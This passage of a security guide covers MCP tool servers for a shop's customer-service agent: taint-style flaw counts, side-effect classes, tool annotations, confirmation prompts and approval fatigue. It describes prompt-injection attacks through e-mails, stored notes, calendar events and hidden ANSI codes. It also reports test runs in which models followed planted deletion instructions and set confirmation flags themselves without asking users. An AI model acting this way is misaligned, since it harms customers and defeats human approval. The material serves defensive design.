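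Every task at the shop begins with a customer's e-mail, so the tighter rules would always apply. The shop could instead split the work between two models. The first reads the e-mail, has no tools, and returns only an order number, a reason from the permitted list and an amount. The second has access to `issue_refund` and sees only those fields. A sentence planted in the e-mail can't reach the second model, but it can still cause the first to choose "damaged" for a lamp that arrived intact. Tighter permissions have the same weakness, because they allow every harmful call that stays within the limits.

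A restriction that ends with the conversation may also end too soon. Invicti points out that an injection written to persistent memory affects every later session that reads it. In the shop, `add_note` can copy a sentence from Monday's e-mail into a record that the agent reads on Friday. The sentence then looks like the shop's own note, unless the database stored its original author.

Tool results can also contain links for the host to fetch. One example in the MCP specification links to a source file with a `file://` address. A host that follows such links needs the same list of permitted destinations as any other URL fetcher.

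### Reported flaws in MCP servers

The best available count of these flaws is 53 vulnerabilities in 45 servers, reported by Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*. A taint-style flaw lets untrusted input reach a sensitive operation, such as a shell command, without an adequate check. The researchers searched the US National Vulnerability Database for "MCP" in February 2026 and found 116 records, of which 35 concerned open-source MCP servers. The other 18 flaws came from the security reports of 100 popular MCP projects on GitHub.

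| Kind of flaw | Number | Taint-style |
|---|---|---|
| Command injection | 27 | Yes |
| Path traversal | 9 | Yes |
| Unauthorized access | 6 | No |
| DNS rebinding, which lets a web page reach a server on the user's machine or network | 4 | No |
| Server-side request forgery | 3 | Yes |
| Code injection | 2 | Yes |
| SQL injection | 2 | Yes |

Taint-style flaws made up 43 of the 53, or 81 per cent, and command injection alone made up half. An attacker could trigger 40 of the 53 through a tool call. These percentages describe reported flaws in public code, not the share of all servers that have a flaw. They may overrepresent flaws that are easy to spot, such as command injection, since a reviewer can search the code for shell calls.

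Maintainers had repaired 41 of the flaws. They replaced the unsafe code with more secure code in 19 cases, sanitised the input in 17, removed the feature in three and isolated it in two. Four of the repairs left the server exploitable. The average repair took 37 days and changed about 204 lines of code in three or four files, although a few large commits could account for much of the average size. The unrepaired flaws had been public for an average of 92 days when the researchers stopped collecting data.

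Shi and colleagues propose SpellSmith, a defence for servers whose code an operator can't change. It reads a tool's definition and estimates which arguments could carry hostile text into a sensitive operation. It adds a warning to the tool's description that names the risk and the kinds of request to refuse. Before each call, it also has the model reconsider the user's intent, the choice of tool and the arguments.

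The researchers tested this with GPT-4o and 792 malicious prompts based on the vulnerabilities they had collected. The table shows the share of attack attempts that succeeded:

| Tool description | Without the second look | With the second look |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.6% | 2.2% |
| General warning about taint-style flaws | 21.6% | 0.7% |
| Warning about the wrong flaw | 9.9% | 0.2% |
| Warning about the risks SpellSmith identified | 6.7% | 0.04% |

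With both measures in place, only one of the 792 prompts ever succeeded. Most of the reduction came from the second look, which cut the rate from 56.6 to 2.2 per cent with the original descriptions. Warnings about the wrong flaw also worked better than general ones, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from making the model cautious rather than from telling it exactly what is wrong.

The experiment leaves out much that an operator would need to know. It used one model, which newer ones have long since replaced. Every prompt was an attack, so the figures don't show how many legitimate calls a cautious model would refuse. The attacks came from the user's side, with a trustworthy server, so they don't cover instructions hidden in a tool's result. Shi and colleagues present their method as less work than repairing code, but it doesn't fix the flaw. Anyone who can call the server directly,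 or through a host without the warnings, can still exploit it.

Both measures are prompt-only under Weng and colleagues' grading, because they work only as long as the model cooperates. They make sense as a stopgap in the weeks before a repair. Operators who use them should check the supplier's original definition against the pin before adding a warning, because the warning changes the digest. A stricter input schema on the host, or a temporary block on the tool, gives stronger protection in the meantime.

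### Three cases from 2025

The Markdownify MCP server has a tool that converts web pages to Markdown. The tool checked only that the address wasn't empty, so a caller could make the server request pages from its own machine or network (CVE-2025-5276). The repair allowed only web addresses and rejected private network addresses. Shi and colleagues report that a user then pointed out that the check was minimal and, because it came from an outside project, had all of that project's known bypasses. They therefore describe the repair as a mitigation rather than a fix.

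The second case is text on a screen. Trail of Bits' *Deceiving users with ANSI terminal codes in MCP* (2025) tested version 0.2.76 of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant for the terminal, and found that the program didn't filter escape codes in tool descriptions or outputs. A malicious server could use these codes to hide harmful instructions in a tool description from the user while the model still read them. The test dates from April 2025 and doesn't show how later versions behave.

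EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's mail and documents. According to DeepStrike, a security-testing firm, one crafted e-mail could have caused data to leak without a click from the recipient. Microsoft rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10, and the National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5. OWASP classifies it as goal hijacking in its list for agents. The attack also depended on sending data out, so a firm limit on where the assistant's output could go would have contained it even after the e-mail had misled the model.

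### Why the flaw keeps coming back

The best-supported reason is that developers of new connectors repeat old mistakes. Programmers have known for decades how to prevent command injection, but it still accounts for 27 of the 53 flaws that Shi and colleagues collected. SQL injection accounts for only two, although database tools were slightly more common than command-running tools in the popular servers they examined. One explanation is that database libraries make the safe method easy to use. Another is that many database tools accept whole queries by design, so nobody reports a harmful query as an injection.

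Schemas can also give a false sense of security. MCP requires an input schema for every tool, so the vulnerable tools had one too. Markdownify's schema required the address to be a string, so internal addresses passed validation. Allowing only a fixed list of websites would have prevented the problem, but it would also have made a general-purpose converter far less useful.

Having to encode text differently for each destination may also cause errors. The supplier's software may show the same note in a web page, an e-mail and a terminal. If the handler encodes the note for HTML when saving it, the terminal shows `&lt;` where the customer typed `<`, and any terminal escape codes remain in the text. It is better to store the original text and encode it for the destination each time a program displays it. The evidence that using the wrong encoding causes errors in practice is thin, because Shi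 and colleagues don't report whether the four failed repairs did so.

Divided responsibility may also contribute. The MCP specification requires servers to sanitise their outputs, but a supplier can't know whether a host will show them in a browser or a terminal. The host's developer might read the same rule and assume that the text is already clean. Claude Code's missing filter is consistent with this, but a single case doesn't show what its developers assumed. The rule is safer if each program sanitises the text it sends to an interpreter, whatever the other program has done.

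Most of the model calls that Weng and colleagues examined had checks around them, though usually incomplete ones. People don't add checks to output they trust blindly, so the weakest explanation is that developers trust a model because its output reads like a colleague's prose. Neither Weng and colleagues nor Shi and colleagues asked developers for their reasons.

Before connecting a new server, an operator can look for the most common of these flaws by searching its code for `os.system`, `shell=True`, `exec(` and `eval(`, as MCP Security Standard recommends. The search takes a few minutes. The shop can't search the code of its supplier's remote server, so it has to ask the supplier for the results of such a review. It also has to ask for permission to run the test with a harmless command on a copy of the server that holds no customer data.

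## Classifying what a tool can do to the world

A call can have valid arguments and contain no hostile text but still erase the wrong customer's record. The contract therefore gives each tool a side-effect class so the host can treat a deletion differently from a lookup. MCP lets servers describe a tool's effects through annotations, but the operator has to decide whether the description is right.

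### The four hints

Annotations have been part of MCP since its revision of March 2025. Apart from a display title, they consist of four hints, each true or false. A Model Context Protocol post from March 2026 lists their defaults and gives an example of what a host can do with each:

| Hint | Meaning when true | Default | What the host can decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing in its environment | false | Whether to skip the confirmation dialog |
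| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may overwrite or remove something | true | Whether to show a warning before the call |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | false | Whether to retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside entities, such as websites | true | How closely to check the result for untrusted text |

Any hint left unset defaults to its most cautious value. The supplier's definition of `issue_refund` sets only `readOnlyHint`, to false, so a host that applies the defaults will treat the tool as destructive, unsafe to repeat and able to interact with outside systems.

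Depending on where the server runs, "outside" could mean beyond the company's network or beyond one machine, so the post recommends treating whatever counts as external for a given tool as a possible source of untrusted content. The shop should also treat the output of `get_order` this way, because its database is closed but contains delivery remarks written by customers.

Hosts vary in how strictly they apply the defaults. `destructiveHint` has no meaning for a read-only tool, so a server should be able to omit it. But according to Glama's *Set destructiveHint in tool annotations*, a copy of a developer's change note, one project began setting it to false on every query because OpenAI's software didn't appear to ignore the hint for read-only tools. A server author who wants predictable behaviour should set all four hints.

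The word "destructive" also covers less than it seems to. Model Context Protocol's reference for its C# library contrasts destructive tools with tools that make only additive updates. A refund adds a payment and overwrites nothing, so an honest supplier could mark `issue_refund` as non-destructive. StackOne, which sells connectors for agents, says in *MCP tool annotations* that it derives the hints from a list of effects, and that only the effect "delete" makes a tool destructive. A refund listed as a "write" would get the same label as creating a support ticket.

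People also disagree about which actions are destructive. In *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026), two coders differed on some reversible or harmless actions, such as renaming a project. Under MCP's wording, a rename is destructive because it overwrites the old name.

### Five dimensions of an effect

Even accurate hints leave out much of what an operator needs to know. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, distinguish five dimensions of a tool's operations:

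| Dimension | Question | Example from the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotence | Does an identical second call have any further effect? | A second refund pays again |
| Invertibility | Can another call reverse the effect? | An employee can remove a note, but not restore an erased record |
| Timing and control | When does the effect reach the outside world, and can the caller hold it back? | A refund goes to the payment service at once |
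| Determinism | Does the same call always have the same effect? | A tool that has a model write an apology may send different words each time |
| Commutativity | Do two calls have the same result in either order? | A refund works before a deletion, but not after it |

A single scale from safe to dangerous can't replace idempotence and commutativity, because which of two calls is safer can depend on the situation. Adding 10 euros to a customer's store credit commutes with other additions, since the final balance is the same in any order, but it isn't idempotent. Deleting a record is idempotent but doesn't commute with a refund. The deletion is therefore safer to retry after a dropped connection, while the addition is safer when two agents work on the same account at once.

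Whether two calls commute depends on both calls and can also depend on the state of the data, so a label on `issue_refund` alone can't express it. Two 30-euro refunds on the same purchase can run in either order if at least 60 euros remain refundable. If only 50 euros remain, whichever runs first succeeds and the other fails.

MCP's hints cover idempotence and partly cover invertibility, but have no field for timing, determinism or commutativity. Trofimov and Novikov also identified what a host would need from a tool to prevent eight kinds of inconsistent outcome, such as a duplicated payment, and found that the hints don't fully express any of these requirements. For example, a tool can use `idempotentHint` to declare that repeating a call is safe, but the hint can't supply a key that lets the server recognise the repeat.

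### Assigning a class

A contract can keep a simple class for quick decisions and record the other properties beside it. The shop uses three classes: read-only tools change nothing, write tools make changes that the shop can reverse by itself, and destructive tools make changes that it can't. Unlike MCP's definition of "destructive", this one includes payments and sent messages but excludes renames that an employee can reverse, which count as writes.

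The reviewer assigns the class in six steps:

1. Read the handler and everything it calls, and use the description only as a list of claims to check.
2. List every effect. Count messages, money and disclosed data as well as changed records, and include effects that follow later, such as an automatic e-mail when a record changes.
3. Choose the class by the worst effect that any allowed argument permits, including the defaults for missing fields. The contract's own stricter schema counts only if the host enforces it.
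4. If the class depends on an argument, split the tool.
5. Record whether a repeated call is safe and how to undo the effect.
6. Record who decided, when, on what evidence and for which digest of the definition. A new release needs a new decision.

Disclosure needs a separate entry in the contract. Nobody can take back leaked data, but the harm depends on what the agent has read. A web search for lamp bulbs reveals nothing of value unless the query also includes a customer's address. Classifying every search tool as destructive would give employees too many warnings.

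Tools that accept a whole program or query are the usual candidates for splitting into separate tools by effect. Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* documents an `execute_sql` tool for BigQuery, its data warehouse, with examples that delete rows, drop a table and drop a whole dataset. Because a tool is classified by the worst effect it permits, this one is destructive even if an agent only ever uses it to read. An operator who wants a read-only tool needs a second one whose database account has no permission to write. Classifying each query by its text would be weaker, because a query can call a function or procedure whose name gives no sign that it runs a destructive command.

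Splitting a tool into classes is easier when the argument has a fixed list of values. For example, a contract could give each `method` of GitHub's merged `pull_request_review_write` tool its own class.

Applied to the shop's four tools, with the shop's stricter schema for refunds, the procedure gives this result:

| Tool | Worst permitted effect | Class | Safe to repeat? | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
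| `get_order` | Gives the model any customer's order, including remarks by outsiders | Read-only | Yes | Nothing to undo |
| `add_note` | Stores planted text that employees and the agent will read later | Write | No, it adds another note | An employee deletes the note |
| `issue_refund` | Pays 500 euros to the wrong customer and sends them another customer's data | Destructive | No, it pays again | Only if the customer returns the money |
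| `delete_customer` | Erases a record for good | Destructive | Yes, the record is already gone | Only from a backup |

The disclosure in the refund row comes from the optional `message` field. Limiting the field to standard replies would prevent the disclosure, but the refund tool would still be destructive.

The contract entry for the refund tool might then look like this, with a made-up reviewer and evidence:

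```json
{
  "tool": "issue_refund",
  "class": "destructive",
  "effects": ["moves money", "sends a message"],
  "can_disclose_data": true,
  "safe_to_repeat": false,
  "undo": "customer must return the money",
  "evidence": "supplier's statement; test refund on A-10398",
  "decided_by": "head of payments",
  "decided_on": "2026-09-07",
  "definition_digest": "sha256:9f2c..."
}
```

The shop can't read the handler on its supplier's server, but it can ask the supplier for a written list of effects. It can also run test calls and check the customer database, the payment account and a test customer's mailbox for changes. Tests reveal only the effects that occur during them. The shop should keep MCP's cautious defaults for anything that remains unclear.

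### What servers declare

An operator might try to copy the classes from the servers' own annotations. The largest count so far suggests that most tools have some. Trofimov and Novikov took a snapshot of the official MCP registry on 27 July 2026 and sent `tools/list` to all 9,234 remote servers in it. Of the 98,291 tools they received from 4,838 servers, 74 per cent had at least one of the four hints.

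Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, found that annotations were less common. He drew 400 local servers at random from the registry's 7,258 active npm packages and tried to start each once, without making repairs or supplying credentials. Of these, 150 never completed the opening handshake, 53 needed credentials and two were unavailable. The 195 that ran offered 2,766 tools, and 58.8 per cent of those had no annotations.

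Much of the difference comes from a single publisher. `pipeworx-io` runs 1,274 of the servers in the census and supplies 44,227 of the tools, or 45 per cent, and every one has all four hints. Leaving it out nearly doubles the share of tools without annotations:

| Sample | Tools | No annotations |
|---|---|---|
| Census of remote servers | 98,291 | 26.0% |
| The same census without `pipeworx-io` | 54,064 | 47.2% |
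| Random sample of local servers | 2,766 | 58.8% |
| Hand-picked local servers, same instrument | about 200 | 41.5% |

The remaining gap between the census and the random sample is almost 12 points. Remote and local servers may differ, since firms that host a server for customers may take more care over its definitions. Chance could also explain much of the gap. In Afsar's sample, 72 servers annotated every tool, 122 annotated none, and no server annotated only some of its tools. One server offered 300 tools, which is 11 per cent of the tools in the sample, so its author's decision whether to annotate could have moved the result by 11 points. Old software is a poor explanation, because 192 of the 195 servers agreed to use a protocol revision that already had annotations.

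The hand-picked servers had a higher annotation rate than the random ones, and Afsar warns against treating the hand-picked rate as typical. But hand-picking doesn't always raise the rate. Of the 1,856 tools that Shi and colleagues examined for their study of taint-style flaws, only 325, or 17.5 per cent, had annotations. An operator should check the annotations on the servers it plans to use, which takes one request per server.

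Many of the hints that do exist carry little information. In the census, 39.9 per cent of tools were marked read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world. Without `pipeworx-io`, the share falls to 7.3 per cent, so this combination mostly reflects one publisher's template. `destructiveHint` appeared on 65.8 per cent of tools, but usually next to a read-only claim, where it has no meaning. Only 12.9 per cent of tools used it where it applies, and 3.1 per cent were marked destructive. Those two figures hardly change without `pipeworx-io`. Trofimov and Novikov didn't call any tools, so the census can't show how many of the declarations are true.

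### How often descriptions match the code

The closest evidence on accuracy concerns tools' descriptions rather than their annotations. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) compares tools' descriptions with their code. It counts a tool as inconsistent if its described function differs from its real one, or if running it has effects that the description leaves out.

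The program DCIChecker first collects the handler, the project's own functions that the handler calls (up to three levels deep), and any sensitive operations such as network requests. It then prompts a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with two opposite questions: whether the description and the code agree, and whether they conflict. If the answers contradict each other, DCIChecker uses a further prompt to compare the reasons and reach a decision.

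The wording of the question made a large difference. Among 400 real tools that the researchers checked by hand, asking only about agreement found 47 per cent of the inconsistent ones. Asking only about conflict found them all, but about a fifth of the alarms were false. The full procedure found 97.5 per cent, with 4 per cent false alarms. Anyone who uses a model to review handlers should ask both questions.

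DCIChecker extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers. Of these, 11.3 per cent had no description, which would have made them hard to judge. The program could compare the other 17,030 and flagged 1,907 of them, or 11.2 per cent. Thirty-five per cent of the servers had at least one flagged tool.

The true rate may be somewhat higher. DCIChecker had passed 200 of the 400 hand-checked tools, but five of those 200 were inconsistent. At that rate, it would have missed about 380 of the 15,123 tools it passed, which would raise the overall rate to roughly 13 per cent.

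Most of the mismatches were not hidden dangers. The most common kind, at 35.4 per cent of cases, was a description that promised more than the code could do. Undeclared side effects were the main problem in 24.8 per cent of cases, or just under 3 per cent of all the tools compared. Each case counts under only one heading, so some side effects sit inside the other categories. Several of the individual cases would have misled a reviewer who read only the description:

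- A tool that claimed to run SQL "safely" on a salary database accepted any command and saved the changes.
- A trading tool promised to ask for the user's approval before placing an order, but placed it immediately.
- A tool for converting local PDF files uploaded them to an outside service.
- A tool for saving generated code also made the file executable.

Carelessness and malice can both produce such mismatches, and the study doesn't distinguish between them. Eight per cent of the servers accounted for 60 per cent of the cases, so a reviewer who finds one false description should check the server's other tools more carefully. The study covers only Python servers, and a tool with a wrong description may still have a correct hint, but the results show that reading the handler is worth the time.

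### Inferring effects automatically

Reading every handler is slow, and *Contract2Tool* tests whether a model can do part of the work. The model receives evidence about a tool, ranging from its name alone to its documentation and records of earlier calls. It then infers the tool's preconditions and effects and labels its risk as low, medium or high.

The method worked well for preconditions and poorly for risk. Given a tool's documentation, models scored 1.00 on preconditions and 0.77 on effects, on a scale where 1 means that they listed every correct item and nothing else. They chose the right risk label for only 67 per cent of the tools, and did no better with schemas and documentation than with the name and description alone. One likely reason is that risk depends on who uses a tool and for what, which its documentation doesn't cover.

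Records of earlier calls helped in identifying effects. For example, the documentation for a calendar search may say that it returns a list of events, while the next step needs the identifier of one event. The record shows that this identifier appears after the call. With both documentation and records, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.98 on effects.

The inferred contracts were also good enough to guide an agent. In 102 tasks with 100 tools, agents succeeded 77.5 per cent of the time when they saw every tool, 98 per cent when software used the inferred contracts to show them only the next useful tool, and 99 per cent when it used hand-written contracts. That result depends mainly on preconditions and effects, so it isn't evidence that the risk labels are reliable.

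All the tools were synthetic, their execution was simulated, and the records came mostly from successful calls. A side-effect class has to capture destructive effects that need an unusual argument, but these would not appear in such records. *Contract2Tool* recommends human review for actions such as sending, deleting and sharing. A sensible use of the method is to have a model draft the list of effects, then have a person add what is missing and choose the class.

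### Whether an untrusted hint is worth anything

The value of annotations was disputed before they entered the protocol. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked during the review how a host could use a flag that it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer argued that hosts should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the display title. The specification ended up calling all annotations hints and letting the host decide how much weight to give them. The library reference, Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, is stricter and states that hosts should never base decisions about tool use on annotations from untrusted servers.

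The usual defense of tool annotations is that many servers are trusted. A company that runs its own servers behind a login can use their annotations to decide which calls need confirmation. A policy can also combine annotations with other information, such as by blocking open-world tools in any session that has read private data. A few false annotations then matter less because the policy doesn't rely on them alone. In practice, the Model Context Protocol project acknowledged in March, most hosts treat installing a server as sufficient proof of trust and make no further distinction.

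The objection is strongest for hints that remove a safeguard. A false `readOnlyHint` can make a host skip a confirmation, so the hint is useless from a server that might lie. A false claim that a tool is destructive only causes an unnecessary warning. An operator can therefore accept hints that add caution from almost any server, but hints that reduce it only from servers it trusts. However, a hostile server could mark every tool as destructive until users stop reading the warnings.

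The dispute matters less for an operator with a contract, because the host follows the class that the operator assigned and uses the server's hint as a cross-check. If the supplier marks `delete_customer` as non-destructive but the shop's reviewer has found that it erases records, the shop should find out who is wrong before it enables the tool.

Five proposals open in March 2026 would let servers declare more, including hints for secrets and for unsafe output. The most developed, SEP-1913, covers trust and sensitivity. Its authors at GitHub and OpenAI based it on gaps they had found while running MCP in production. An interest group now reviews these ideas together, and its April charter listed four drafts, including SEP-1862 on checks before a call. The group can recommend changes but can't make them, and its Model Context Protocol page still lists the same four hints as the existing set.

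Two of the group's open questions concern the problems above. One is whether annotations could change between calls, which would let `execute_sql` count as read-only for one query and destructive for the next. The other is whether results could carry annotations too, which would let `get_order` mark a delivery remark as a customer's words. Both changes would still depend on the server's annotations being true.

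One maintainer, Jonathan Hefner, objected to an early draft because he couldn't see what a host would do differently with the new information. Whether a host would act differently is a good test for any addition. A hint that a tool moves money would pass, because a host could apply a spending limit. Firms that run both the host and the server needn't wait for a standard. MCP already lets them put their own fields in a tool's `_meta` block, though other companies' hosts will ignore those fields.

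### Risk from combinations

A class describes one tool, but an attacker can combine several tools that are harmless on their own. Simon Willison, a software developer, coined the term "lethal trifecta" for three capabilities that make data theft possible when an agent has them all: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. Researchers have demonstrated the danger of combining tools by hiding instructions in a Google Calendar event, which an agent read through an MCP server and followed using a local tool that ran code. Users often connect servers from different suppliers in one session, so no supplier can judge the risk of the whole set.

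The shop's agent has all three capabilities without using a destructive tool. Suppose a stranger writes that order A-10432 hasn't arrived and asks the agent to confirm the delivery address. The agent calls `get_order`, which is read-only, and puts another customer's address in its reply. A policy that requires approval only before destructive calls wouldn't stop this.

The contract should therefore also record whether each tool reads private data, returns text written by outsiders or can send data out. The host can then combine these entries for all the tools in a session, along with channels that aren't tools, such as the customer's e-mail and the agent's reply. The MCP post quotes one suggestion to block any action that could leak data, or require a person's approval for it, once untrusted content has entered the session.

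That rule would stop the shop's agent from answering anyone, because every task starts with an e-mail from outside. The shop has to limit one of the capabilities instead. If the server applies the `customer_id` check to `get_order` as well as to refunds, the tool returns only the data of the customer who wrote in. If the host also sends replies only to the address in the customer's record, the stranger can't use a stolen order number to get any data.

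Every new tool can undo this arrangement. Suppose the shop adds a web search so that the agent can look up lamp specifications. The search is read-only, but a planted instruction could now make the agent put a customer's address into a query, which goes to an outside company. The shop would have to review the whole set of tools again, or copy the specifications into its own database and leave the search tool out.

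## Asking a person before a destructive call

Once a tool has a side-effect class, the operator can decide which of its calls need a person's approval. The Model Context Protocol recommends that a person be able to refuse any call, but this recommendation doesn't specify which program should ask for approval. The host can ask before it forwards the call, or the server can ask after receiving it.

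### The host's prompt and the server's question

The host can ask the user for confirmation without any support from the server. When the model proposes `delete_customer`, the host holds the call, shows a dialog and forwards the call only if the user agrees.

The server's question takes a longer route, called elicitation. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) describes the messages:

1. With each request, a host that can put questions to a user declares that it can.
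2. The server receives the call, holds back the deletion and returns a result marked `input_required`, with a question and a small schema for the answer.
3. The host shows the question and the name of the server that asked it.
4. The host sends the call again with the user's response, which is `accept`, `decline`, or `cancel` if the user closed the dialog without choosing.

If the form has a checkbox called `confirm`, a user can submit it with the box unticked. The host then returns `accept` with `confirm` set to false, so the handler has to check both values. The box also shouldn't default to true, because hosts that support defaults should then show it already ticked.

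Servers used to initiate requests for a person's confirmation before a destructive call. The 2026-07-28 revision no longer supports this, according to Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026), so developers have to rewrite that code in older servers.

A `tools/call` request has no field for recording that a user has approved it, and a tool definition has no field for indicating that the tool prompts for approval. The server therefore can't check whether the host has prompted the user, and the host can't check in advance whether the server will, so the user may get two prompts for the same call or none.

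If the host can't relay a server's question to the user, the server must either go ahead anyway (fail open) or refuse (fail closed). MCP requires servers to handle this case but doesn't specify which to choose. *When Neither Side Confirms* describes a server in the official registry that fails open. Its tool for dropping a whole database asks for confirmation if it can, and otherwise drops the database. Cline, LibreChat and two other popular hosts neither relay such questions nor show a prompt of their own by default, so with any of them the tool can drop a database without anyone's approval. Some server developers deliberately leave confirmation to the host. The developers of a server for QGIS, a mapping program, skip their own confirmation "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves".

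### What servers and hosts do by default

That assumption is usually wrong. *When Neither Side Confirms* measured both sides from source code and sorted destructive tools into five tiers by what the server does before the call takes effect:

| Tier | What the server does | Estimated share of destructive tools |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Nothing | 70% |
| T1 | Labels the tool destructive, but never asks | 20% |
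| T2 | Requires a confirmation that the model can supply | 8.9% |
| T3 | Asks the user if the host can relay the question, and otherwise proceeds | 0.2% |
| T4 | Refuses unless a person has answered | 0.5% |

About 90 per cent of destructive tools therefore have no confirmation on the server (95 per cent confidence interval 82 to 95). The split between the first two tiers is much less certain, because the interval for T0 alone runs from 43 to 88 per cent.

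From the registry's 17,554 public repositories written in Python, TypeScript or JavaScript, the researchers took the 200 with the most stars and 800 at random from the rest. A program found 16,711 tools in the code and flagged 1,995 as possibly destructive, for instance because a name contained "delete" or "send". The researchers set aside 100 of these, which they had used to develop the program, and drew 366 from the remainder. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon independently labelled each tool after reading its code, and Claude Opus 5.5 settled their disagreements. This left 269 destructive tools.

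Two people then labelled 60 of the tools without seeing the models' answers, and their tier matched the models' for 58. They were sure whether the tool was destructive for 56 of the 60, and agreed with the models on 51 of those. The other five were reversible or harmless actions that the models had called destructive. The tiers therefore look reliable, but the count of destructive tools is probably a little high.

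The weak point was the flagging program, which missed 83 per cent of the destructive tools in the 40 repositories where the researchers had every tool listed. None of the missed tools asked a person first, and the 90 per cent figure includes an estimate for missed tools. When any one of the repositories with missed tools was left out, the figure stayed between 87 and 91 per cent.

Elicitation was rare and mostly fragile. In 19 of the 1,000 repositories, 168 tools use it by default before a destructive action. When the host can't relay the question, 38 of them refuse, 30 proceed, and 100 fall back on a flag that the model can set.

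The researchers also studied 41 popular open-source hosts, made up of 25 applications and 16 software development kits (SDKs) for building agents. An AI coding agent traced what each host does with an ordinary tool call in a fresh installation. A second agent from another vendor repeated this for 20 of the hosts and reached the same result each time.

| Default for an ordinary call | Hosts |
|---|---|
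| The host prompts the user | 7, including VS Code, Gemini CLI and Zed |
| The tool's annotations decide | 1 (Codex CLI) |
| A language model decides | 1 (Qwen Code) |
| No approval step | 32, including Cline, Goose, n8n and all 16 SDKs |

Labelling a tool as destructive changed nothing on 39 of the 41 hosts, because some of them ask a person for approval with or without the label and the rest never ask. Twelve of the 16 SDKs offer an approval option or a hook that runs before each call, but the operator has to switch it on.

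When each destructive tool is paired with each host, the call runs without any approval step in 60.7 per cent of the pairs with applications and 74.9 per cent of the pairs with all 41 hosts. Among the applications, a host prompt covers 31.9 per cent of pairs and a server prompt only about 3 per cent. The result depends heavily on which hosts are included. Adding seven closed-source applications, such as Claude Code and Cursor, lowers the share of application pairs without an approval step to 47.5 per cent, though the researchers took those products' behaviour from documentation. The study counts pairs rather than calls or users, and an operator can change a default.

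The researchers also tested live what happens without an approval step. They planted a deletion instruction in a tool's result and connected five low-cost models through four SDKs. Four of the models carried out the deletion in 479 of 960 runs, and the fifth never did. Stronger models may resist more often.

### Which change would help most

The same data allow an estimate of what other defaults would do. For the 25 applications, the results are:

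| Change | Destructive, runs unapproved | Destructive, server refuses | Not destructive, user is asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host relays the server's questions | 56.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
| Every host prompts unless a tool's annotations call it safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool fails closed | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

Better support for elicitation changes little because so few tools use it. Prompting for every tool not marked read-only or non-destructive works far better, since most destructive tools have neither mark. The remaining 5.4 per cent are tools that their authors declared harmless. If the tools that the flagging program missed were included, the figure for all 41 hosts would be at least 10.6 per cent.

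The drawback is that users would see more prompts. Among tools that proved harmless, the share of pairs in which the user has to answer a question would rise from 32.5 to 82.6 per cent. The researchers measured this only on tools that their program had flagged, so the figures don't cover all harmless tools. A host that follows the contract's side-effect classes avoids most of these prompts.

Failing closed on its own would break most integrations. It would also reject calls that a user had just approved in the host, because the server can't see that approval. The researchers propose that hosts declare whether they obtain human approval, so that a server would refuse a call only when nobody was asked. The server would still have to trust the declaration.

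### A confirmation flag is not approval

A tool in tier T2 might refuse to delete a customer unless the call contains `confirm: true`. The model writes the arguments, so it can set this flag itself. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash set such a flag on its first call in 135 of 160 runs, before the server had asked for it and without consulting the user. The user had requested those deletions, so no harm followed. But in runs with a planted instruction, models also set the flag in 127 of 169 attempts where the planted text hadn't mentioned it.

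Some servers return a preview and a token that the model must send back to proceed. The model can copy the token as easily as it can set a confirmation flag. Either method may catch a mistake by giving the model a chance to reconsider, but an approval has to come through a channel that the model can't write to. A flag could serve as approval if the host hid it from the model and set it only after a person had agreed.

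### Approval fatigue

A prompt gives no protection if the user clicks "approve" without reading it. People who see many prompts tend to do this, which is known as approval fatigue.

The largest experiment comes from a vendor. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approved 97 per cent of permission prompts. Most commands are probably safe, so that figure alone proves little. The company therefore hired 1,053 testers through a research firm and had one prompt in each session replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 13.6 per cent refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

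Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing prompts with its classifier, and the announcement doesn't say how often the classifier blocked harmless commands in the experiment. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a mistake would have no consequences for them. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests, which suggests that people can do this kind of review.

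Surveys by researchers with no product to defend show the same pattern. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers about seven kinds of agent action, and 64 per cent often approved at least one kind without close review. The most common was access to the internet, outside services and connected tools, at 36 per cent. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 per cent still approved actions this way, compared with 67 per cent of the rest, which was not a reliable difference. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, found that 47.7 per cent of 107 practitioners said they read requests carefully, and a third said they had become less careful over time. Both surveys rely on self-reports, so people may be less careful than these figures suggest.

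Failures of user review have contributed to damage in practice. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) traced 105 of 290 reports partly to such failures. In 80 of those 105, the user had turned on automatic approval.

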